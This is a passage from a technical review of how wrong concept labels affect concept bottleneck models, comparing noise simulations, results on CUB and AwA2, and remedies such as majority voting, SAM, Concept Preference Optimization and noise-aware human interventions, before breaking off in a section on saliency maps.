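Researchers usually study the effects of noise by deliberately changing some of the labels in an existing dataset. Park, Mun and colleagues (*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025) and Penaloza and colleagues used five methods between them.

| Noise model | What the researchers change | Real error it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | Every concept label, with the same probability | Careless answers |
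| Neighbouring flips | A label and the next one on the list | Regular confusion of similar options |
| Flips within a group | Labels in one group, such as wing colour | Brown wings that look red in a certain light |
| Flips graded by confidence | 10% of labels with the top confidence rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on | Guesses about features that are hard to see |
| Flips tied to the task label | Concept labels, but only in examples whose task label is also changed | A photograph filed under the wrong species |

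Flipping each label independently is the most common way to simulate label errors, and probably the least realistic. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 photographs. Flipping 20% of the labels removes 20 correct "present" labels and adds 180 false ones, so only 80 of the 260 "present" labels are correct. To make the same errors, an annotator would have to report the concept in many photographs that lack it. Park and colleagues defend the method as a starting point because it lets them vary noise in the concept labels and the task labels separately.

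Flipping a label to a neighbouring option resembles real confusion only if similar options are next to each other on the list. Flipping within a group avoids that problem. Grading by confidence is the only one of the five methods that accounts for how hard a particular photograph was to label. However, Penaloza and colleagues treat CUB's lowest rating as the least confident answer, whereas Saralajew and colleagues explain that it means the feature was not visible. Grading by confidence therefore only raises the chance that a hidden feature's label is flipped, when the correct label would be "absent" every time.

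All five methods also treat the existing labels as clean, so "20% noise" on CUB means 20% on top of any errors already in the dataset. None of them reproduces the systematic errors that come from voting. If the females of a species have brown bellies but are labeled white-bellied by the vote, every photograph of a female has the same error, and collecting more photographs of the species would repeat it.

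## What happens to a model trained on wrong concept labels?

A modest share of wrong concept labels can sharply reduce a CBM's task accuracy while its concept accuracy stays fairly high. Park and colleagues measured this in the most detail, using CBMs trained on CUB and on AwA2's animal photographs. The concept predictor was InceptionV3, a standard image network, and the label predictor was a single linear layer. They flipped each concept label with the same probability, then trained the two parts independently. They also gave the same share of photographs a random wrong task label, but accuracy fell almost as much when they corrupted only the concept labels.

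| Concept labels flipped | CUB task accuracy | CUB concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

On CUB, 10% noise lowered task accuracy by 17 points. At 40% noise, the model classified only 1 bird in 25 correctly, although its concept accuracy had fallen by just 11 points. On AwA2, task accuracy fell much more slowly at first. It dropped nine points by 30% noise, then another 35 between 30% and 40%.

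Park and colleagues also report a concept alignment score, which measures how well a model's internal representations line up with the true concepts. On CUB it fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 71.8% at 20% noise and 58.4% at 40%. On AwA2 it fell from 76.4% with clean labels to 75.0% at 20% noise and 68.5% at 40%.

The collapse on CUB does not depend on the choice of network. At 40% noise, two other image networks reached task accuracies of 0.9% and 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. A two-layer label predictor did slightly worse than the linear one. More structured errors, such as confusing one wing colour with another, reduced accuracy about as much as independent flips.

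### Wrong concepts and wrong answers

Wrong task labels did far less harm than wrong concept labels at the same error rate. Park and colleagues attribute this to the label predictor being a single linear layer, which has little capacity to memorise wrong labels. Under independent training, wrong task labels also cannot affect the concept predictor, because it is trained without them.

However, at the same 40% noise rate, a CUB photograph has about 45 wrong concept labels out of 112 but at most one wrong species label. The wrong species labels are also spread across the 199 other species, each of which gets about 0.2% of a species' photographs. The correct species keeps 60%, so it is still about 300 times as common as any particular wrong one. A yes-or-no concept has only one possible wrong label, so the right label is only 1.5 times as common as the wrong one.

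If developers know the rule that links concepts to the answer, they can use it in place of a label predictor learned from task labels. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests this on images of boards filled with digits, where a board is valid only if it satisfies every constraint. With up to 30% of the task labels flipped, the CBM with the fixed rule was more accurate than both a CBM that had to learn the rule and an ordinary network. The fixed rule protects only the step from concepts to answer, so wrong concept labels can still damage the concept predictor.

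### Why high concept accuracy can hide a useless model

Concept accuracy is averaged over 112 concepts, so 96.5% means about 4 wrong values per photograph and 85.4% means about 16. Two similar species may differ in only a few concepts, so 16 errors can easily make the predicted concepts match the wrong species.

The average also doesn't show what happens to rare concepts. The table below extends the earlier example of a concept present in 100 of 1,000 photographs to other rates of random label flips.

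| Labels flipped | True "present" labels left | False "present" labels added | Share of "present" labels that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 30% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 40% | 60 | 360 | 14% |

At 40% noise, the labels mark the concept as present in 42% of the photographs, and only one in seven of those labels is correct. Park and colleagues see the same effect in CUB, where the clean labels include many rare concepts and a few common ones, but most concepts appear about equally often after 40% of the labels are flipped. They suggest that this makes rare but informative concepts harder to learn.

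A network that learned only how common each of these labels is would give every photograph a 42% probability of having the concept. It would therefore always predict "absent" and be right for 90% of the photographs. Most labels in CUB are "absent", so a model could have an overall concept accuracy of 85.4% even if it had lost most of the information that distinguishes one bird from another.

Even when 40% of the labels are flipped, they still contain a signal, because a photograph with the concept has a 60% chance of being labeled "present", compared with 40% for one without it. A learner with enough examples could average the noise away, but it would need at least 16 times as many at 40% noise as at 10%. This is because the number of examples needed to detect a gap between the two probabilities rises with the inverse square of the gap's size, and the gap is 80 points at 10% noise but 20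 points at 40%.

CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. If a network recognises the species and in effect takes a majority vote over that species' labels for a concept, the vote almost never fails at 20% noise. Counting ties as failures, it fails about once in 60 times at 30% noise and once in 6 at 40%. That would explain why the damage accelerates so sharply at the highest noise levels. It may also explain why AwA2, which has about 750 images for each kind of animal, is more robust.

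A network that had learned to detect white bellies could combine the labels of all white-bellied species, so it should do better than this. But Saralajew and colleagues argue that models can reach the very high concept accuracies reported on CUB only by inferring some concepts from the species.

The label predictor can then amplify the errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) tests this step separately by moving selected concept predictions to the wrong side of 0.5 without changing training. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong values grew, and it fell faster for a linear label predictor than for one that compares the whole list of concept values with a typical list for each class. The paper suggests this is because a weighted sum lets an error in one heavily weighted concept dominate the result.

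### Do a few concepts account for the loss?

Park and colleagues flipped all concept labels at the same rate, but accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. They call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average drop across all 112 concepts, which was true of about 23% of them. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. They write in the abstract that the corruption of the susceptible concepts "accounts for most performance loss".

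Part of this concentration follows from the definition, because a group selected for above-average drops will always account for more than its share of the total drop. If the drops were spread evenly between zero and twice the average, half of the concepts would count as susceptible, and they would account for three quarters of the total drop. The actual concentration is much stronger. The figures imply that about 15 of the 16 wrong values in a typical photograph belong to the susceptible quarter of concepts.

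Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are more ambiguous in meaning, but they flipped labels without regard to meaning. A simpler possibility is that noise makes the model drift towards predicting "absent". Park and colleagues identified susceptible concepts one species at a time, starting with Le Conte's sparrow, and class-level labels give each concept a single correct value for the whole species. A model that drifts towards "absent" would therefore be wrong about the concepts a species has and right about those it lacks. That would produce this split, including the accuracy below 50% for the susceptible group, and would explain why they found similar susceptible concepts each time they repeated the experiment with different random flips.

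Whether these concepts cause most of the loss in task accuracy is a separate question. Park and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence:

- In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor were all susceptible. This is less surprising if the susceptible concepts are mostly the ones a species has, because those are natural evidence for it.
- Correcting just one highly susceptible concept raised task accuracy by around 10 points at 20% and 30% noise, and correcting fewer than five often brought it up to the level of a model trained on clean labels. But they chose the five concepts separately for each species, so the choice itself depended on the right answer. The comparison, random correction, will mostly confirm "absent" values that were already right.

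A more direct test, which Park and colleagues do not report, would flip only the susceptible concepts' labels during training and compare the result with flipping an equal number of the other concepts' labels. Their results show that the wrong predictions are concentrated in concepts that matter for the answer, but not that noise in those concepts' training labels causes most of the loss.

### How much damage remains after every concept is corrected

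Interventions can separate damage to the concept predictor from damage to the label predictor. If a person supplies the correct value of every concept, any remaining error comes from the label predictor. Park and colleagues simulated this on CUB.

| Labels flipped in training | Task accuracy, no corrections | Task accuracy, every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
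| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

The near-perfect score after clean training is expected, because CUB's class-level labels practically identify the species. But even with those labels, a label predictor trained at 40% noise (last row) gets nearly half of the birds wrong, which is worse than the clean model does without them.

At noise levels up to 30%, most of the damage is in the concept predictions. At 40%, the label predictor is badly damaged too. This is consistent with independent training, in which the label predictor learned directly from the flipped concept labels.

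Label noise also changed the weights the model gave to concepts when predicting the answer. For Le Conte's sparrow, the ranking of the most influential concepts was mostly intact at 20% noise. At 40%, informative concepts such as "grey back" had lost nearly all their weight, and irrelevant ones had gained influence. Someone reading these weights as an explanation would therefore be misled about how the model gets from concepts to an answer, as well as how it gets from pixels to concepts.

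Partial corrections helped much less. Correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised task accuracy from 50% to 62% at 20% noise, but only from 4% to 6% at 40%. A few wrong corrections hardly affected the model trained on clean labels but caused marked further losses in those trained on noisy labels.

### Why other studies found less damage

The effects were much milder in other experiments with similar noise rates, and the training method explains a good deal of the difference. Park and colleagues used independent training for their main results, but they also tried the other two methods on CUB.

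| Labels flipped | Task accuracy, independent | Task accuracy, sequential | Task accuracy, joint | Concept accuracy, independent and sequential | Concept accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 59.3% | 69.2% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 47.0% | 59.8% | 89.1% | 67.6% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.1% | 50.1% | 85.4% | 57.3% |

At 30% noise, sequential training reached twice the task accuracy of independent training. Both methods produce the same concept predictor, so the difference comes entirely from the label predictor.

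A likely reason is that noise changes the scale of the predictions. If 40% of the concept labels were flipped, a perfect learner would give a present concept a probability of 60% and an absent one 40%. An independently trained label predictor has learned from zeros and ones, so it treats each absent concept as almost half present. A sequentially trained one learns from the compressed probabilities and can adjust to them.

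Joint training preserves task accuracy best, but apparently by sacrificing concept accuracy. At 40% noise on AwA2, the jointly trained model had a task accuracy of 81.7%, down from 88.8% with clean labels, and a concept accuracy of 57.4%. Because the task labels train the whole network, it can learn to identify the animal even if the concept labels are nearly useless. The predicted concept values then leak information about the answer and no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

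Oddly, these concept accuracies on CUB closely follow the share of training labels that were still correct (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%). A network could produce this pattern by memorising individual flips and then giving each new photograph the labels of the most similar training photograph. But scoring good predictions against flipped test labels would produce nearly the same numbers. Park and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, so the exact size of the drop in concept accuracy is uncertain.

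Penaloza and colleagues randomly flipped 10 to 40% of the concept labels, left the task labels clean, and trained all their models jointly. They reported performance losses of up to 25% in some cases. These losses are much closer to Park and colleagues' results for joint training than to the collapse under independent training.

They found that concept embedding models (CEMs) kept their task accuracy much better than ordinary CBMs when concept labels were randomly flipped. A CEM's vectors can carry more information that the labels do not supply, but its concept predictions are less robust to the flips than its task accuracy. In Park and colleagues' tests on CUB, a CEM's concept accuracy fell from 94.7% with clean labels to 79.2% at 20% noise and 60.0% at 40%, and its task accuracy also declined steadily.

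The advantage of CEMs did not extend to Penaloza and colleagues' test of a noise-resistant training method, in which the rate of label flips depended on annotator confidence. With standard training, the CBM's task accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, which is within the variation between runs, but the CEM's fell from 80.0% to 70.4%. The CBM did so well partly because the noise was moderate. More than half of CUB's labels have the top confidence rating, and only 10% of those were flipped. The overall flip rate was between about 15% and 24%, depending on how the other ratings are distributed.

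The mildest results come from Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Concept-Based Models*. They studied federated learning, in which institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. They added noise to the concept labels of two synthetic medical datasets, ASIA, which has 8 variables describing lung disease and its symptoms, and ALARM, which has 37 variables from patient monitoring. In each, one variable is the task and the others are concepts. They tested a CEM and C²BM, a model in which concepts can depend on one another.

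At 30% noise, task accuracy was slightly higher than with clean labels in all four combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for the CEM on ALARM, where the clean score itself varied by 2.8 points between runs. Concept accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

Fenoglio and colleagues trained the concepts and the task together, so the training method is again part of the explanation. They also replaced predicted concepts with recorded values at random during training, a technique meant to make a model respond better to interventions. But several other differences made their test easier than CUB:

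- The datasets have 10,000 to 15,000 examples and far fewer concepts than CUB, so there is more data with which to average out the noise.
- The inputs are not images. A small network encoded the concept values themselves, and the researchers mixed the result with random noise.
- The concepts were hardly needed for the task. In the main experiments without label noise, an ordinary network scored 80.5% on ASIA and the CEM scored 80.7%. On ALARM, the scores were 72.7% and 72.8%.

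The study therefore doesn't contradict the results on CUB, and it provides little evidence about photographs or X-rays, but it does allow a comparison between wrong labels and missing ones. On ASIA, hiding 90% of the concept labels left the CEM's task accuracy almost unchanged and reduced its concept accuracy by only 1.8 points. Corrupting 90% of them reduced task accuracy from 81.3% to 72.5% and concept accuracy from 91.0% to 15.5%, so an annotator who is likely to be wrong may do less harm by leaving the label blank.

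The effect of wrong labels depends not only on the training method but also on the number of examples per class and how much information the answer needs from the concepts. Even with independent training, models lost only nine points on AwA2 at 30% noise, compared with 51 on CUB.

Stable task accuracy does not mean that the concept predictions are still correct. When Fenoglio and colleagues corrupted 60% of the labels on ASIA, the CEM kept a task accuracy of 81.3%, the same as with clean labels, but only 16.1% of its concept predictions were correct. At that rate a label is wrong more often than right, so the model learned most of the concepts backwards. The label predictor was trained together with the concept predictor, so it could still use the reversed values to predict the task label. A doctor who relied on task accuracy would not notice that most of the symptoms and conditions in the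 model's explanation were reversed.

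## Can training methods or human correction make up for wrong labels?

Developers can correct many random labeling errors before training by taking a majority vote. CUB's labels are class-level, so a vote within each species will usually correct random flips. A special training method should outperform this vote or work in cases where voting doesn't.

### What a majority vote can repair

CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, or 24 once developers set a fifth of them aside for validation. If each label has a probability γ of being wrong and the errors are independent, a vote over n photographs fails with probability

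Σ C(n, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over all i ≥ n/2,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i photographs out of n. This counts ties as failures. The table shows how many of a photograph's 112 concept labels would be wrong.

| Labels flipped | Wrong labels before the vote | After a vote over 24 photographs | After a vote over 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
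| 20% | 22.4 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 33.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 40% | 44.8 | 23.9 | 19.6 |

At 20% noise, the vote removes more than 99% of the errors. A CBM trained on the corrected labels should come close to the 74% task accuracy that Park and colleagues measured with clean labels, compared with 50% without the vote. At 40% noise, the vote removes only about half of the errors, and the remaining errors are the same in every photograph of the species. On AwA2, which has far more images per class, the vote would almost never fail even at 40% noise.

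The vote relies on the task labels to group the photographs. Suppose 20% of the photographs are also filed under the wrong species, and other species have a given concept 10% of the time. The label for a concept that the species has is then wrong in about 31% of its photographs, and a vote over 30 photographs fails about 1 time in 50.

Neither Park and colleagues nor Penaloza and colleagues compare their methods with a vote, although both test them mainly by flipping class-level labels. A vote can't help with instance-level labels, such as those for the knee X-rays, or correct an error that most photographs of a species share. A better training method would be most useful in these cases, which random flips on CUB don't represent.

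### Sharpness-aware minimization

Park and colleagues train their CBMs with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a general method that favours network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Ordinary training minimises the loss ℓ(w) at the weights w. SAM minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(w + ε).

For example, suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 1.00 within the distance ρ, and another has a loss of 0.20 that rises only to 0.30. Ordinary training favors the weights with a loss of 0.10, while SAM favors those with a loss of 0.20.

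Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights and move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point and use it to update the original weights w.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is meant to make a network less likely to memorise individual wrong labels, but it requires two gradient computations per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the training time. Park and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear model, a simplified version of SAM acts like a penalty on large activations and large final-layer weights, which limits how much the model can adjust to fit an unusual label. Real concept predictors are much deeper and not linear, so this result may not apply to them.

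The next table gives the results for independently trained CBMs.

| Labels flipped | CUB task accuracy, ordinary training | Gain from SAM (points) | AwA2 task accuracy, ordinary training | Gain from SAM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 4.7 | 86.5% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 57.7% | 4.1 | 85.5% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 50.4% | 3.9 | 82.3% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 23.3% | 5.2 | 77.1% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4.0% | 1.0 | 41.9% | 4.7 |

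On CUB, SAM helps about as much with clean labels as with noisy ones, so most of the gain looks like a general improvement in training. Flipping 20% of the labels lowers performance by 24.0 points with ordinary training and 24.8 points with SAM. On AwA2, the same noise lowers it by 4.1 points with ordinary training and 2.0 with SAM, which suggests some resistance to noise. CUB's "clean" labels contain errors too, so part of SAM's 4.7-point gain on them could come from resisting those errors, but the experiment can't separate that from a general improvement in training.

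The evidence for SAM is stronger with other image networks. On CUB with 20% noise, SAM raised task accuracy from 49% to 61% with ResNet-18 and from 31% to 47% with a vision transformer. On clean labels, it raised accuracy by about 4 points for each network. Park and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between runs. At 40% noise, both networks' accuracy stayed below 4% with or without SAM.

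SAM mainly improves accuracy on the concepts that Park and colleagues call susceptible, those whose accuracy falls more than average under noise. At 40% noise, SAM raised accuracy on these concepts from 39.6% to 43.7%, so more than half of the model's predictions for them were still wrong.

Park and colleagues also compared SAM with two established remedies for noisy labels, label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy. At 20% noise on CUB, SAM reached 50.4% task accuracy, label smoothing 46.8% and symmetric cross-entropy 48.0%. But ordinary training had also reached 50.4% in the main experiments, which used different settings. The difference in settings alone can matter as much as the method. At 10% noise, SAM scored 61.8% in one set of experiments and 67.7% in the other.

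### Concept Preference Optimization

Penaloza and colleagues change the loss function instead. They adapt Direct Preference Optimization, which trains language models on pairs of answers where people preferred one answer to the other. Their version, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), needs no new annotations because it makes its own pairs. For each image x, CPO samples a list of concept values c′ from the model's predicted probabilities and treats the recorded labels c as preferable to c′. This assumes only that the recorded labels are better than the sampled values, not that they are correct.

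Let π(c|x) be the probability that the model gives to a list of concept values, π₀(c|x) a prior probability, and σ the sigmoid function. The loss is the average of

−log σ( log[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − log[π(c′|x)/π₀(c′|x)] ).

With a uniform prior, which gives every list the same probability, the two π₀ terms cancel. For a single yes-or-no concept, let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. There are two cases:

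- If the model draws the recorded label, the difference inside the sigmoid is zero. The loss is then log 2 whatever the weights are, so the example has no effect on training.
- If the model draws the opposite value, the loss is −log σ(log[p/(1 − p)]), which simplifies to −log p. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for concept labels.

If p is the probability the model gives the recorded label, it draws the opposite value with probability 1 − p, so CPO's gradient is on average the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 1 − p. Both losses push the concept's logit towards the recorded label, cross-entropy with strength 1 − p and CPO with average strength (1 − p)².

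Because 1 − p is never more than 1, Penaloza and colleagues conclude that the norm of CPO's expected gradient is no larger than that of cross-entropy. Their proof leaves out the part of the gradient that runs through the image network. When that part is included, contributions from different images can cancel, so the bound need not always hold.

They then prove that removing the wrong labels changes the gradient no more under CPO than under cross-entropy. But CPO shrinks every label's contribution to the gradient, including those of the correct labels. Multiplying the cross-entropy loss by 0.01 would reduce the change even further without making training any more robust.

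A more informative measure is how hard a wrong label pushes compared with a correct one.

| Model's probability for the true value | Cross-entropy: correct label, wrong label | Ratio | CPO: correct label, wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.20, 0.80 | 4 | 0.04, 0.64 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.05, 0.95 | 19 | 0.0025, 0.9025 | 361 |

By this measure CPO is worse, because labels that match the model's prediction have almost no effect on training, while labels that contradict it continue to change the model. This makes the model less certain. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the model can't distinguish them from the correct ones. Trained with cross-entropy, the model gives the true value a probability of 80%. With CPO, the odds are √(0.8/0.2) = 2, which is a probability of 67%. Both probabilities are above 50%, so the theory gives no reason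 to expect more accurate concept predictions from CPO.

However, extra caution can be useful. In one example, Penaloza and colleagues covered up a bird with white underparts in an image. The model trained with cross-entropy gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.01, while the one trained with CPO gave it 0.53, which is reasonable when the bird is hidden. Over the whole dataset, they describe the difference between the two models' responses to covered regions as modest.

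The experiments support CPO better than the theorem does. In the table below, concept AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher value to an example that has a concept than to one that lacks it, so 0.5 is chance. All the models are jointly trained CBMs on CUB. "Within groups" means the researchers changed labels within a group such as wing colour.

| Training labels | Task accuracy, cross-entropy | Task accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
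|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Flips graded by annotator confidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 0.876 | 0.913 |
| 10% noise within groups | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% noise within groups | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% noise within groups | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% noise within groups | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

Penaloza and colleagues also flipped labels independently, but present the results only as plots. CBMs trained with CPO lost the least task accuracy, and in some cases lost hardly any even at 40% noise.

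CPO adds 4.7 points of task accuracy with clean labels, 6.0 with label flips graded by confidence, and 9.8 with 40% noise within groups. About half of its largest gain is present without added noise, and the rest seems to come from resisting the noise. The concept predictions benefit much less. At 40% noise, CPO keeps task accuracy at 78%, but its concept AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.695, almost as far as with cross-entropy. Leakage can keep the task predictions accurate, but CPO does little to keep the concepts reliable as an explanation.

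The comparison may also favour CPO because Penaloza and colleagues found it helpful to replace 25% of predicted concepts with recorded values at random when training CEMs and CPO models, but don't mention doing so for ordinary CBMs. The CEM results avoid this problem because both versions used the replacements. CPO improved CEMs by 0.7 points with clean labels, 5.3 with flips graded by confidence, and 6.9 with 40% noise within groups. The size of the 5.3-point gain is uncertain because the CEM trained with cross-entropy varied by about 5 points between runs in that test.

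CPO adds only about 5% to the time for each pass through the data. In sequential training, it improved task accuracy on clean CUB labels by only about 1 point. Penaloza and colleagues don't report results for sequential training with noisy labels.

### A known rule can't rescue wrong concepts

A fixed rule for deriving the answer from the concepts protects against wrong task labels but not wrong concept labels, and a strict rule can make concept errors more harmful.

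The boards in *Measuring What Matters* are Sudoku grids with 27 constraints, one for each row, column and block. If the model gets each constraint wrong independently with probability ε, it rejects a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is about 50% for ε = 2.5%. In practice the errors cluster, because one misread digit can affect three constraints. At 97.5% concept accuracy, 25% of the boards had at least one wrong concept, and at 92.3% accuracy, 59% did. These errors came from hard-to-read images, but errors learned from wrong labels would affect the rule's output in the same way.

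### Correcting the most uncertain concepts first

If training leaves many concepts wrong, a person can still correct some of them while the model is in use. Park and colleagues recommend starting with the concepts the model is least sure about. They rank concepts by the entropy of the predicted probability ĉ:

H(ĉ) = −ĉ log ĉ − (1 − ĉ) log(1 − ĉ).

They would prefer to correct the most susceptible concepts, but finding those requires a model trained on clean labels, so they use uncertainty instead.

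They simulated the corrections on CUB.

| Labels flipped in training | No correction | 10 random concepts | 5 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 76.8% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

At 20% label noise, correcting five well-chosen concepts adds 21 points, while training with SAM alone adds about 4. However, the correction requires someone to answer five questions for every bird.

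The method fails at 40% noise, partly because that much noise also badly damages the label predictor. The ranking also becomes less informative, because even a perfect learner's probabilities are then only 0.6 and 0.4. Entropy at those values is 97% of the maximum, so clear cases look almost as uncertain as doubtful ones. At any noise level, the method misses concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

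Park and colleagues give a proof that ranking by uncertainty approaches ranking by susceptibility, but it assumes most of what has to be proved: that a concept's susceptibility is proportional to its uncertainty, apart from a small random error. In their data, susceptibility and uncertainty were positively correlated among the susceptible concepts but had no consistent relationship among the rest.

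Class-level labels also make these simulated corrections unusually informative. *Measuring What Matters* instead trains a CBM on 25 CUB species with the crowd workers' original labels for each photograph, and corrects the concepts most likely to change the answer. Correcting up to ten concepts raised task accuracy only from 39.6% to 42.5%, although correcting all 312 raised it to 70.6%. This was a single run with a different selection rule, so the comparison with class-level labels is rough. Corrections worked better on the seven-point skin dataset, where clinicians had labeled the concepts. Correcting up to five of the seven concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%.

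### When the person is wrong

These simulations assume that the person is always right.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026; not the lead author of the noise experiments) proposes LC-CBM, a model that allows for errors in people's answers about concepts. It learns typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes. One might represent all-black birds. For each image, the model estimates a weight πₖ for each latent class k and a probability pₖⱼ that concept j is present in that class. When a person says that concept j is present, the model multiplies each πₖ by pₖⱼ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the person says it is absent, the model multiplies by 1 − pₖⱼ instead. The new weights change the predictions for all the other concepts too.

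To allow for mistakes, a noise-aware intervention assumes that the person answers wrongly with probability ε. It replaces pₖⱼ with the probability that the person says "present":

(1 − ε) × pₖⱼ + ε × (1 − pₖⱼ).

Suppose a model uses the image to give a weight of 0.9 to the class "all black" and 0.1 to "mostly brown". The probability of a black crown is 0.95 in the all-black class and 0.05 in the brown one. The bird has a black crown, but the person says it doesn't. If the model treats the answer as certain, the weight of "all black" falls to (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or 32%. If it assumes a 20% error rate, the probability of a "no" changes from 0.05 to 0.23 for the all-black class and from 0.95 to 0.77 for the brown one, so the weight falls only to 73%. A second answer that fits the all-black class would raise the weight again.

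Park tested this on CUB by flipping 10% or 20% of the simulated answers. The scores are task accuracy averaged from no corrections to all 112. The stochastic CBM in the table models how concepts depend on one another, while the hard CBM treats them as independent.

| Model | Treatment of answers | 10% of answers wrong | 20% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | Trusted | 92.9% | 83.0% |
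| Hard CBM | Noise-aware | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Stochastic CBM | Trusted | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Stochastic CBM | Noise-aware | 91.1% | 84.0% |
| LC-CBM | Trusted | 95.9% | 82.3% |
| LC-CBM | Noise-aware | 97.4% | 93.7% |

When 20% of the answers are wrong, LC-CBM does no better than the other models if it treats every answer as correct, but about 10 points better if it allows for errors. The hard CBM does worse when it allows for errors. It can only soften every answer, for example from 1 to 0.8, which weakens the correct answers along with the wrong ones and doesn't check any answer against the rest.

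CUB is a favourable test for this kind of checking because its class-level labels contain at most 200 different combinations of the 112 concepts, so a wrong answer stands out. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles with machine-generated concept labels. With 20% of the answers wrong, noise-aware LC-CBM scored 78.5% and the noise-aware stochastic CBM scored 76.9%.

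The method also assumes that the error rate is known and is the same for every concept. *Measuring What Matters* shows why the second assumption matters, using a CBM that sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. Two helpers corrected the model, each right about 80% of the time overall. One was a simulated expert, equally reliable on every concept. The other was a language model that could see the picture but did no better than chance on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

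The CBM classified 84.5% of the robots correctly without help. With up to one correction per robot, accuracy rose to 88.6% when the expert helped and fell to 83.9% when the language model did. When the researchers swapped the two helpers' answers about knees and left everything else unchanged, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model.

Asking the expert for more corrections also lowered accuracy, from 88.6% with up to one correction to 86.6% with up to three and 86.0% when the expert could correct every concept. This is probably because the model was already more than 80% accurate on the easier concepts, so the expert replaced more correct values than wrong ones.

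## Do concept predictions depend on the right part of the image?

A model can predict a concept accurately without using the right part of the image. To test for this, researchers have computed concept saliency maps and hidden parts of images to see which predictions change. On CUB, both approaches suggest that concept predictions often depend only weakly on the part the concept describes. Results on other datasets are more mixed, and some of the scores are easy to misread.

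### Two meanings of misalignment

The mismatch that Hu and colleagues describe, between concept saliency maps and input saliency maps, could mean either of two things:

- The concept's map misses the part of the image that a person would look at. An example is a map for "white belly" that highlights the head.
- The concept's map differs from a map of the features that the model uses overall, such as the saliency map for the predicted species.

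A concept map that misses the relevant part is faulty, but one that differs from the species map isn't necessarily, as the earlier example of the white throat shows. A match isn't always a good sign either. If a model infers every concept from the head, all its concept maps may match its species map even though most of them highlight the wrong part.

The examples that Hu and colleagues publish concern the part that the concept names. They are maps for several bird species and two types of white blood cell, which Hu and colleagues describe as showing "reasonable localization" of the concept regions. Other researchers have also mostly asked whether the prediction depends on the named part. Saralajew and colleagues come closest to the other comparison. In one test, they check whether hiding a part changes the species prediction but not the concept prediction.

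### The first saliency maps

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, computed concept saliency maps for CBMs trained on CUB and compared them by eye with the parts of the bird. They used plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image. For "wing pattern", they averaged the maps for "solid", "spotted" and "striped", and the result highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Both problems appeared with joint and with independent training, so the task label's influence during joint training cannot fully explain them.

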